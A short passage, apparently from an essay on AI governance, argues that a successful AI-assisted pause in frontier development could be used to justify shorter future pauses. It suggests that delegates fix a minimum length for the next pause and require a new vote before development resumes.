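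Even a successful pause could become a reason to resume AI development sooner the next time. If AI helped delegates reach agreement in a month, somebody could argue that the next convention needs only a week. The delegates could guard against this by fixing the minimum length of the next pause before the first one ends, and by requiring a new vote before frontier development resumes.
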